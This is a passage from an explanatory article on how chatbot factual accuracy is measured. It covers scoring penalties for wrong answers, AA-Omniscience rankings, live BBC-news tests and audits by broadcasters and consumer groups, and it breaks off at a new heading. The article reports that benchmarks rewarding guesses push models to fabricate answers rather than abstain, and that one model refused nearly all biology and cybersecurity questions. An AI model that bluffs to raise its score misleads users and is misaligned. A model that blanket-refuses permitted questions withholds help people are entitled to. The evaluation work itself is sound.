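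Accuracy does not separate wrong answers from refusals, which matters when comparing OpenAI's two small models, o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, 23.0 percent to 17.3 percent, but it answered 73.5 percent of the questions wrongly, compared with 23.1 percent for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini is ahead under each of the other four scoring rules, and most people who need a correct date would probably prefer it.

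### The price of a wrong answer

These rules differ in how much worse they score a wrong answer than no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If a chatbot has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p). This is higher than the zero it would get for abstaining when p is greater than k/(1 + k), the break-even confidence.

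Say a chatbot is 70 percent sure that Mohammed Racim was born on June 24, 1896. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in AA-Omniscience, the break-even confidence is 50 percent. Answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the chatbot should answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the break-even confidence is 75 percent. Answering now earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points on average, so the chatbot should abstain.

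Plain accuracy penalizes wrong answers no more than refusals, so any guess is worth making. Under F1, the penalty depends on the model's current score. One more answer raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half of the current F1, so the weakest models can gain from the least likely guesses. Claude Opus 4, with an F1 of 28.3, would have gained from any guess with more than a 14 percent chance of being right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed more than 28 percent.

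If Opus 4 had guessed on all 645 questions it declined and got a fifth of them right, its F1 would have risen from 28.3 to 32.1, but its score for correct minus incorrect answers would have dropped from 2.9 to −35.8.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than Opus 4 until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 1.32 points, after which Opus 4 leads. However, all 13 models score below zero once the penalty exceeds about 1.27 points, so a chatbot that declined every question would beat them all. That range includes every penalty at which Opus 4 leads Gemini.

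These calculations use the replies as given. A model might have abstained more often if the question had included the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from OpenAI, argues that models keep making things up partly because of how people score them.

The paper's example is a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Over 365 such questions, guessing earns about one point, and replying "I don't know" earns none. Plain accuracy therefore ranks a model that gives about 364 wrong birthdays above one that always abstains. The paper proves more generally that if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best strategy, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

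Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, including ones for math and coding, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rating scale that may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair reply containing a made-up fact. Companies want their models to do well on these tests, so training pushes the models toward guessing, much as students learn to bluff on exams that don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding another hallucination test would help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

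The proof about guessing is hard to dispute. The claim about training is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally, and the September 2025 results only partly support it. Eight of the 13 models attempted more than 94 percent of the questions, which fits the claim. But four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined more than half. Both companies presumably cared about the same popular tests, so the incentive evidently doesn't force a company to build a model that guesses.

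### Stating the price in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that the question itself should state the penalty. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and explain that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. This is the break-even formula turned around. A threshold of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1, 75 percent gives 3, and 90 percent gives 9. (The paper says 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

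Some human exams already work this way. India's JEE engineering entrance exam penalizes wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. Students can read the rules and decide when a guess is worth it.

If the penalty is hidden, developers must choose how cautious to make their models, and no choice suits every test. Stating the penalty in the question could let one model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Testers could also check whether the model makes fewer mistakes as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues want to state the penalty in tests companies already care about, such as the coding test SWE-bench.

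A model may fail to recognize when it is likely to be wrong. In an example from the paper, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A stated penalty for wrong answers would lower such a model's score but might not change its replies.

People also don't usually mention penalties for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something. A company could train a model to be careful when a question includes a confidence threshold, and the model might still make up an answer when someone just asks for a birthday. A good score on the new kind of test would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

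The size of the penalty is also debatable. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it should ideally reflect the harm a mistake would do, which depends on who is asking and why. They consider this impractical and accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary or even random, as long as the instructions state them. This is fair to the models, but someone choosing a chatbot still needs a ranking based on a penalty that fits their own use.

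Sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude. A birthday wrong by one day scores the same as one wrong by a century. In a long biography, a single false detail could make the whole reply count as wrong. Kalai and colleagues concede these points but think three categories are still better than two.

A high penalty for wrong answers can also reward refusals too much. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. The model that declined most often still attempted 42 percent of the questions. The researchers suggested that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answers everything and gets half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0.

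### Who leads AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't state the penalty. In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 percent right but gave fewer wrong answers, and led with a net score of 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16 percent right but still finished above GPT-5. Its hallucination rate was 26 percent, compared with GPT-5's 81 percent.

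Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 on October 27, 2026. It removed the questions that had become too easy and the ones that were already public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points as a result. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page showed these leaders in the following weeks, before the company added Claude Fable 5.2:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
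| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) | Claude Fable 5.1 (46) |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (68%) | Claude Fable 5.1, lower effort setting (67%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (66%) |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (4%) | Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) | Command A+ (14%) |

Each measure has a different leader. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 got 68 percent right and has a net score of 46, so it must have got 22 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Carbon leads on net score because it gave far fewer wrong answers, although it also gave fewer right ones.

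With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, Fable 5.1 would score 57 and Carbon about 56. That gap is too small to rank them from rounded numbers, so Carbon's lead depends on the full-point penalty.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three on net score. Its accuracy can't have been above about 48 percent, or its net score would have been higher than Fable 5.1's. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. A model that knows very little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer almost every question it doesn't know the answer to.

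The net score and the hallucination rate can also rise together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50 percent. Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain, but its extra correct answers made up for the extra mistakes.

By November 17, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra's hallucination rate was 59 percent. At that rate, it would need an accuracy of about 71 percent to match Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54.

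In the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent and "non-hallucination" for 5 percent. If non-hallucination is simply 100 minus the hallucination rate, a model that declined every question would get 5 of those 15 points.

### Refusals for safety reasons

A model may also refuse a question for reasons unrelated to whether it can answer. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that send some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions, and it included the older model's answers in the score. The Claude entries in the table above may also include answers from other models.

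*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two sets of results that Vals AI, another testing company, published for Fable 5. One set includes the older model's answers to questions Fable 5 refused, which is closer to what a user gets if the product makes the same substitution. The other counts every refusal as a failure, so it measures what Fable 5 answers by itself, which can be much less than it is able to answer. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

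## Automated tests of live chatbots on the day's news

Tests built from the day's news avoid most contamination, but they need new questions every day, so evaluators automate most of the work.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, a team mostly from Stanford, ran such a test for two weeks in February 2026. They put 2,100 questions to six models with web search and collected 12,600 replies (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026).

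### Two weeks of BBC news

Each day from February 9 to 22, the software collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for these services, so the articles are not translated from an English feed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then used the language of the articles to write 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each with one right option and four wrong ones.

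One of the Hindi questions, in translation, is "What percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian?" The options are 5, 7, 10, 12 and 15 percent, and the right answer, from the BBC article, is 7. The wrong options had to be plausible, such as a near miss or a number that applies to a larger group. The position of the right answer rotated from A to E, so favoring one letter gave no advantage.

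All six models got the day's questions at about the same time, usually around 3 p.m. in the region concerned, and each used its own company's search tool. They had to reason about the question, cite their sources and pick a letter. A program then read the letter.

Suzgun and colleagues describe the chatbots they tested as production systems but queried them through APIs, so the results apply only approximately to the companies' apps.

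This table shows the percentage of right answers:

| Model | US & Canada | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
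| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash got about one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in seven. GPT-4o mini is an older, smaller model that the researchers included for reference.

### How much the options help

People don't usually give a chatbot five answers to choose from, so the researchers asked one day's questions (from April 6, 2026) both with and without the options, which gave 850 pairs of replies. Three automated graders, which agreed closely, judged the free responses. The models got 86.9 percent right with options and between 70.2 and 71.1 percent without them, depending on the grader.

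Random guessing explains only part of this gap. If the models had guessed at random on the questions they failed in free response, their score would have risen from 71 percent to about 77 percent when they were given options. To reach 87 percent, they must have picked the right option on more than half of those questions.

The answer options helped GPT-5 with a question about gun licenses in British Columbia. It calculated a rate of about 6,050 licenses per 100,000 people. One option was impossible because it implied more than three licenses per resident, and others didn't fit the province. GPT-5 chose the closest remaining figure, 6,240, which was right. Without the options it would presumably have answered 6,050, which a grader might well have marked wrong.

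Multiple-choice options can also lower a model's score. When asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 answered A, then correctly explained that it was the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D. Malformed answers like this one account for 137 of the 1,497 errors in the main test.

The six models ranked in the same order in both formats, which is reassuring, but their scores were far apart to begin with. The drop in free response ranged from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, so two models a few points apart on a multiple-choice test could easily swap places. Gemini 3 Pro's figure is less certain because it covers only four of the six languages.

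Suzgun and colleagues treat their main scores as upper limits and expect accuracy in real conversations to be close to the free-response figures or lower. A multiple-choice score of 95 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot answers correctly without options. However, the free-response graders also marked "I could not find" as incorrect, so some of the 16-point drop may come from abstentions, which don't mislead users.

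### With search turned off

When the researchers disabled web search, the chatbots' accuracy on the US & Canada questions fell from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent. The drop was largest for Grok 4, at 46 points, and smallest for GPT-5, at 31.

A model can correctly answer half the questions about events after its training. Many of the questions concern familiar people or long-running stories, so the model can often infer which of the five options is most likely.

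Free-response questions leave much less room for guessing. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) asked for short written answers about news from November and December 2025. Without search, GPT-5.2 got 21.5 percent right, Gemini 3 Pro 20.5 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 13 percent. Some of these correct answers were still guesses. For example, when asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models inferred that it was the CIA from the agency's history of covert operations. The questions were also harder than the BBC ones, so the format explains only part of the difference in scores.

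Newer models still depend heavily on search. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 144 English questions about facts that change over days or weeks. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49 to 70 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34 to 65.

### Why the answers were wrong

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors in the BBC test into eight categories, and the majority decided.

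| Type of error | Share | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The model used a source on the same topic with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The model had the right information but gave a malformed answer |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The model preferred its own reasoning to the evidence |
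| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | The model linked a fact to the wrong person, place or organization |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | The model misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | The model confused dates or used old information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | The model missed a word such as "proposed" |

The first two categories make up 71.5 percent of the errors, and Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is retrieval rather than reasoning. These labels are rough, because the three models all agreed on only 54.5 percent of the errors and each chose a different category for 9.4 percent.

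Searching and reasoning are also hard to separate. When Claude was asked for the budget per episode of the TV show *Heated Rivalry*, it found two sources that put it at less than 5 million Canadian dollars, which matched the right option. But it chose 3.6 million because another source gave that number, apparently in US dollars. Gemini 3 Pro made a similar mistake about US tariff revenue. It found several estimates, including the right option of $240 billion, but chose $320 billion.

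Hu and colleagues tested whether models failed because other pages distracted them. When a model failed a question, they gave it only the pages that contained the answer. If it then succeeded, they put the other pages back. If it failed again, they attributed the error to distraction. They found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed mainly in reasoning about the pages, often after finding the right ones.

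In a second experiment, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly when it saw only the correct pages. Its accuracy fell to 55.6 percent when the researchers added outdated and off-topic pages, and to 34.0 percent when they also added fabricated pages and old pages with new dates and hid the web addresses.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Many of the 144 questions came from a set that experts had revised until leading models failed, so conflicting evidence is probably more common in those questions than in ordinary news. The BBC study's labels also don't come from reruns, so some of its "source divergence" may be what Hu and colleagues call distraction. Better search would help with the BBC questions, but it wouldn't fix every error in the top two rows of the table.

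### When another source disagrees with the BBC

When asked what percentage of the world's mariners are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10 percent and cited a shipping website. English-language shipping reports commonly put the share at 10 to 12 percent, while the BBC's Hindi article put it at 7. The question didn't mention the BBC, so 10 percent was a reasonable answer, but the test listed both 10 and 12 as wrong options.

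In a similar case, the BBC reported that the TV show *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok calculated an average of 4.95 million from figures for each season, chose five million, and was marked wrong.

Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong". They accept that the answers are defensible as general knowledge, but count them as errors because the questions target a specific claim in a specific article. They add that a chatbot didn't have to find the BBC article, since any source with the same fact would do. This defense works well when other outlets repeat the BBC's figure, but not when they report a different one. The researchers acknowledge that their literal scoring penalizes some materially correct answers, and they plan to check the questions more closely.

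Counting every source-divergence error as correct would raise average accuracy only from 88 to 92 percent. Accuracy would rise from 79 to 87 percent in Hindi and from 89 to 93 percent in French, so Hindi would still be well behind.

### The Hindi gap

All six models did worst in Hindi. The researchers say this is because the search often misses the Hindi article and returns an English source with different details.

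The models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site when answering Hindi questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because English Wikipedia received only 3.1 percent of those citations, compared with 2.2 percent for the most-cited Hindi-language outlet.

The test without search is more convincing. With search off, accuracy in Hindi was near 60 percent, about the same as in English. Turning search on added less in Hindi than in any other language, only 15 points for GPT-5. If the models understood Hindi poorly, they should have done worse in it without search too.

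The choice of articles explains some of the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the models did worse on these topics in every language. But Hindi scores were still lower when the researchers compared only education questions.

All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may also matter because search engines adjust their results to the user's location. The researchers concede that someone in India might have got more Hindi sources.

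*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that location isn't the only factor in which news sources language models return. The study compared search engines with four language models on 1,901 news events and varied the user's location and language. For local users, 41.3 percent of the news that search engines returned was local, and the models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The study looked at sources rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether the models' answers were worse.

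*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 200 puzzles that require clues from at least two languages. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 69.7 percent. Across all ten, staying in the language of the question or in English caused only 5.8 percent of the errors. More often, the models searched in the wrong languages or in only some of the right ones. News questions usually need only one good source, so relying on English may still be a bigger problem there.

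### A competitor wrote the questions

Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on questions it had written itself, so the questions may have favored it. Suzgun and colleagues respond that it wrote them from BBC text, that the position of the right answer rotated, and that every model got the same questions. The last point does little to address this concern, because questions that suit Gemini would still give it an advantage over the other models.

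Gemini 3 Flash lost only about 11 points in free response, one of the smallest drops. It would probably have lost more if its lead came from recognizing answer options it had written. The researchers put any remaining advantage at roughly one point and warn against relying on gaps of that size. Gemini's lead over Grok is only 0.6 points, which could also be chance. The advantage is much too small to explain Gemini's 10-point lead over GPT-5.

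### Some chatbots can't read the BBC

The BBC tells many AI companies' crawlers not to access its site and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore this. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports how often each model cited the BBC. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5 percent of its replies, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1 percent and GPT-5 in 0.2 percent. Claude and GPT-4o mini never cited it. The Gemini figures may be too low because Google's API returned citations as redirect links that hide the cited page.

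Google's researchers dropped questions from SimpleQA Verified if the source restricted crawlers. The BBC test takes every question from the BBC, which restricts crawlers, so a company that respects those restrictions is at a disadvantage.

The researchers concede this, but note that models that hardly ever cite the BBC can still do well. Claude scored 90 percent and GPT-5 scored 85, so most of the answers must be available elsewhere. Access to the BBC could still have a smaller effect and explain part of Grok's 4.6-point lead over Claude. The reason for the lead matters to anyone who takes the ranking as a measure of how good the models are, though not to someone who just wants correct news.

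### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news they ask about. To imitate this, the researchers changed one fact in each of 100 US & Canada questions and added a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer", which was the intended choice.

For example, the BBC reported that, by the Center for Progressive Reform's count, the White House had started or completed 53 percent of the policies in Project 2025. The altered question attributed the count to the Heritage Foundation and asked for the percentage, with 53 percent as option A.

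The researchers tested four models, leaving out GPT-4o mini because of its low scores and Gemini 3 Flash because it had written the questions. The four scored between 88 and 96 percent on ordinary questions.

| Model | Flagged the false premise | Chose the intended answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

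GPT-5 did barely better than the 17 percent expected from random guessing. Claude flagged far more false premises than Grok but chose the intended answer much less often. Suzgun and colleagues see noticing the error and finding the right answer as separate abilities. In their view, Claude often noticed the error but failed to find the right answer, while Grok's search often led it to the right facts even when it hadn't noticed the error.

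The scoring may be a simpler explanation. A chatbot might reply that the figure is 53 percent, explain that it comes from a different organization, and pick A. The user has learned everything they need, but the answer is scored as wrong. Another chatbot might find no count by the Heritage Foundation and pick "Insufficient information" without pointing out the error, and its answer is scored as correct. Replies like these would produce the pattern in the table.

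The first column probably matters more to users. One altered question, about the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., included the false claim that he had died at 84. His father was the one who had died. GPT-5 gave the son's birth name, picked the closest option and never mentioned that the son was alive.

The researchers describe these results as suggestive, since they come from 100 English questions with one style of planted error.

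### Earlier and later tests

Live news tests are older than ChatGPT. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) collected about 30 questions a week from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Over the first year, the best system, GPT-3 with Google search results, answered 66.5 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Its score fell to 58.4 percent when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, and to 34.6 percent in free response, where the answer had to match the reference exactly. People using Google got 96.7 percent on a sample of 300 multiple-choice questions.

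The BBC scores are much higher, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Suzgun and colleagues have no human score of their own because they couldn't organize human testers quickly enough each day. The causes of error look similar in the two studies. In the first six weeks of the older test, retrieval errors affected 34 percent of GPT-3's answers and reading errors 13 percent, so retrieval caused about 72 percent of the mistakes.

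Zhang and colleagues found that changing the search tool could reverse the ranking of two models. When they gave every model the same tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82 percent of their news questions right and GPT-5.2 got 74. With the companies' own search tools, Claude fell to 40 percent and GPT-5.2 rose to 90. The researchers couldn't see inside those tools or control how many searches the tools made, so the cause is unknown. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions, which may have helped GPT-5.2, its successor.

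A later test of newer models produced a very different order from the BBC study. *NewsBench* (2026) gave four models 3,135 news prompts and checked their whole replies for false claims. It found at least one in 8.9 percent of replies from GPT-5.5, 24.6 percent from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41.1 percent from Claude Opus 4.7 and 42.9 percent from Grok 4.3. In February, Grok had come second and OpenAI's models last. The models are new versions, but the method also changed, and a long reply has more chances to include a mistake than a single-letter answer.

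*LiveSearch* (2026) avoids two of the BBC study's problems by limiting itself to finance. It stores each question as a program that calculates the current answer from professional financial data, so the answer doesn't depend on a news article or a competitor's model. Over three days, the correct answer changed for 70 percent of the questions. Six recent models with web search got between 70.9 and 76.7 percent right.

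## Audits by fact-checkers, journalists and consumer groups

Auditors judge the whole reply, and they usually publish the result as one striking percentage. These percentages differ enormously.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, found a significant issue in 45 percent of AI assistants' news answers (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The British consumer group Which? gave six AI tools between 55 and 71 points out of 100 for consumer advice. *Introducing NewsBench*, by Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, reports that 90 percent of answers about the US midterm elections were flawed. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports much better results. The US public radio network and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots debunked false stories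 about three-quarters of the time. A month later, Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported that Saturn, a British AI company, had found a failure rate of 57 percent on financial questions.

| Audit | Questions | Products | Headline figure | What counts against a reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EBU and BBC | 30 on news | 4 free assistants | 45% had a significant issue | One significant issue on any of five criteria |
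| Which?, 2025 | 40 on consumer topics | 6 tools | 55 to 71 out of 100 | Lost marks on any of five criteria |
| Which?, 2026 | 15 on money | 5 free tools | 60 to 68 out of 100 | Lost marks on any of five criteria |
| Forum AI | 3,136 on news | 4 chatbots | 90% of election answers flawed | One failure on accuracy, bias or sources |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 on false stories | 6 chatbots | About 75% debunked | Not clearly rejecting the false story |
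| Saturn | 121 on finance | 17 free and paid models | 57% failed | Any required item missing or wrong |

### Sourcing counted with accuracy

For the EBU study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and ranged from "Where is Elon Musk from?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Most broadcasters translated them, so the study covers 14 languages.

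Journalists at each broadcaster rated the replies on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing (adding judgments that aren't in the cited source). For each criterion, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A toolkit from the BBC/EBU project describes a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

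Of the 2,709 replies, 31 percent had a significant issue with sourcing, 20 percent with accuracy and 14 percent with context. The headline figure of 45 percent is the share of replies with at least one significant issue of any kind. Reading it as the share of wrong answers more than doubles the share with a significant accuracy issue.

Which assistant comes last also depends on sourcing. The final column below, the difference between the other two, is the share of replies that had a significant issue but no significant sourcing issue.

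| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Only other significant issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Almost all of Gemini's bad replies had a sourcing problem. Many may also have had other problems, so without the sourcing criterion its rate of bad replies could be anywhere from 4 to 76 percent. These figures show that Gemini was much worse at citing its sources in mid-2025, but not whether it got more facts wrong.

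The wording of the questions made sourcing harder. Each one began with a request to use sources from the broadcaster running the test, such as "Use DW sources where possible". Few people ask for news that way, and an assistant trying to comply may credit the broadcaster with something it never reported. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as fact and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

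Journalists are well placed to catch this kind of mistake because they know their own coverage. Their employers also have an interest in the result. The EBU's members want more control over how AI companies use their reporting, and the foreword includes a call for regulators to step in.

The choice of questions also affects the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of replies to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of replies to a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The World Cup question has one right answer that hardly anyone disputes, while the trade war question mixes fast-moving facts with opinion, so journalists had to judge how well a reply handled both.

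In a similar, earlier audit by the BBC, 51 percent of the replies had a significant issue. In the new study, the BBC's figure was 37 percent. This drop is better evidence of improvement than the difference between the BBC's old figure and the 45 percent for all broadcasters, because the other broadcasters worked with different languages, sources and journalists.

### How 36 percent becomes 90 percent

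For NewsBench, Forum AI collected 12,542 replies from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts helped define a good reply. The company then adjusted a set of AI judges until their verdicts matched the experts' consensus 86 percent of the time, and used them to grade the replies on accuracy, neutrality and source quality.

Ninety percent of the election answers failed on at least one criterion. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story, adds that nearly 36 percent of all election answers contained a factual error. The other 54 percent failed only on bias or sources, so the judges found no factual error in three-fifths of the flawed answers.

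Rates on separate criteria add up quickly. If failures on the three criteria are independent, the share of answers with at least one failure is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c),

where a, b and c are the three failure rates. With 36 percent for accuracy and 60 percent for each of the others, this comes to 90 percent. A chatbot could get almost two-thirds of the answers factually right and still pass only one in ten.

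It isn't clear which failures made up the rest of the 90 percent. Across all topics, almost a quarter of the replies failed on neutrality and about 15 percent cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer failed twice, 36, 25 and 15 percent add up to only 76. The election answers must have been more biased or worse sourced than average, or the source criterion must cover more than state-controlled outlets. Forum AI also objects to some commercial sources, such as an online ammunition shop that Claude and Grok cited on gun regulation.

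Some of these failures would matter little to a reader. When asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state-run tabloid, which is a strange source, but the answer could still be correct. Others are more serious. Claude credited campaign quotes to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, when NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

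The criteria also produce different rankings, which a combined measure hides. ChatGPT made false claims in by far the fewest replies (see the NewsBench figures in the previous section), but it cited state-controlled media in 51 percent of its foreign policy replies, more than any other chatbot. Claude had the best average source quality but made factual errors in about four out of ten replies.

A composite score also magnifies grading errors. If a judge wrongly failed a flawless reply 7 percent of the time on each criterion, independently, the reply would fail overall about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, which seems reasonable because Forum AI graded the replies with its own model.

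Error rates also depend on how recent the news is. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* quotes rates of 26 percent for "evergreen" prompts and 44 percent for breaking news. An auditor could therefore change the overall rate substantially just by changing the mix of prompts.

### Election questions with no errors at all

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search feature practical questions, such as how to register to vote, when the primary is and who is running for governor. In September and October 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's replies and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a factual error. In a second round of 402 replies in January and February 2026, the researchers found none.

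This result doesn't contradict Forum AI's, because a registration deadline appears on an official website, while many of Forum AI's prompts concerned contested political issues. The second round also covered only three states, down from six. Partway through that round, Google began replacing its written answers with nine words of standard text and a list of links. Such a reply can hardly contain a factual error about an election, so part of Google's improvement comes from the new format.

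The replies that contained text left out a lot. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor in 88.9 percent of cases. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4 percent of all replies. States United considers mentioning the website the most important measure of how useful a reply is to voters. If the researchers had failed every reply that didn't mention it, ChatGPT's failure rate would have risen from zero to about 61 percent.

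### All or nothing in finance

Saturn's 57 percent comes from the strictest scoring standard. According to Randall, a reply passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The company asked each of 18 models 121 questions five times and excluded one retired model from the headline result.

Under such a rule, a fairly accurate model can often fail when the list of requirements is long. Suppose an answer needs eight items and a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, independently. It will get all eight right only 43 percent of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). That happens to be the average pass rate that Saturn reported.

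Most of the failures were omissions. Missing figures, limits and deadlines accounted for 18.4 percent of failures, and other incomplete answers for 37.1 percent. Fabricated rules accounted for 6.1 percent of failures, or about 3.5 percent of all replies. Counting omissions makes sense because a missing tax deadline can be expensive, but "wrong most of the time" suggests errors more like the fabricated rules.

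In the Saturn test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst among the free models, failing 82 percent of the time. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61 percent of the time. But Haiku 4.5 had the best mean score on CitizenQuery-UK, which gives credit for each correct claim. The two tests used different questions and compared Haiku with different models, but the scoring probably explains much of the contrast.

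Saturn serves more than 750 financial advice firms, whose human advisers compete with free chatbots for customers. The published rule makes clear what the 57 percent means, but Saturn chose what each answer had to include, and a longer list would have produced a higher failure rate.

### Marks out of 100

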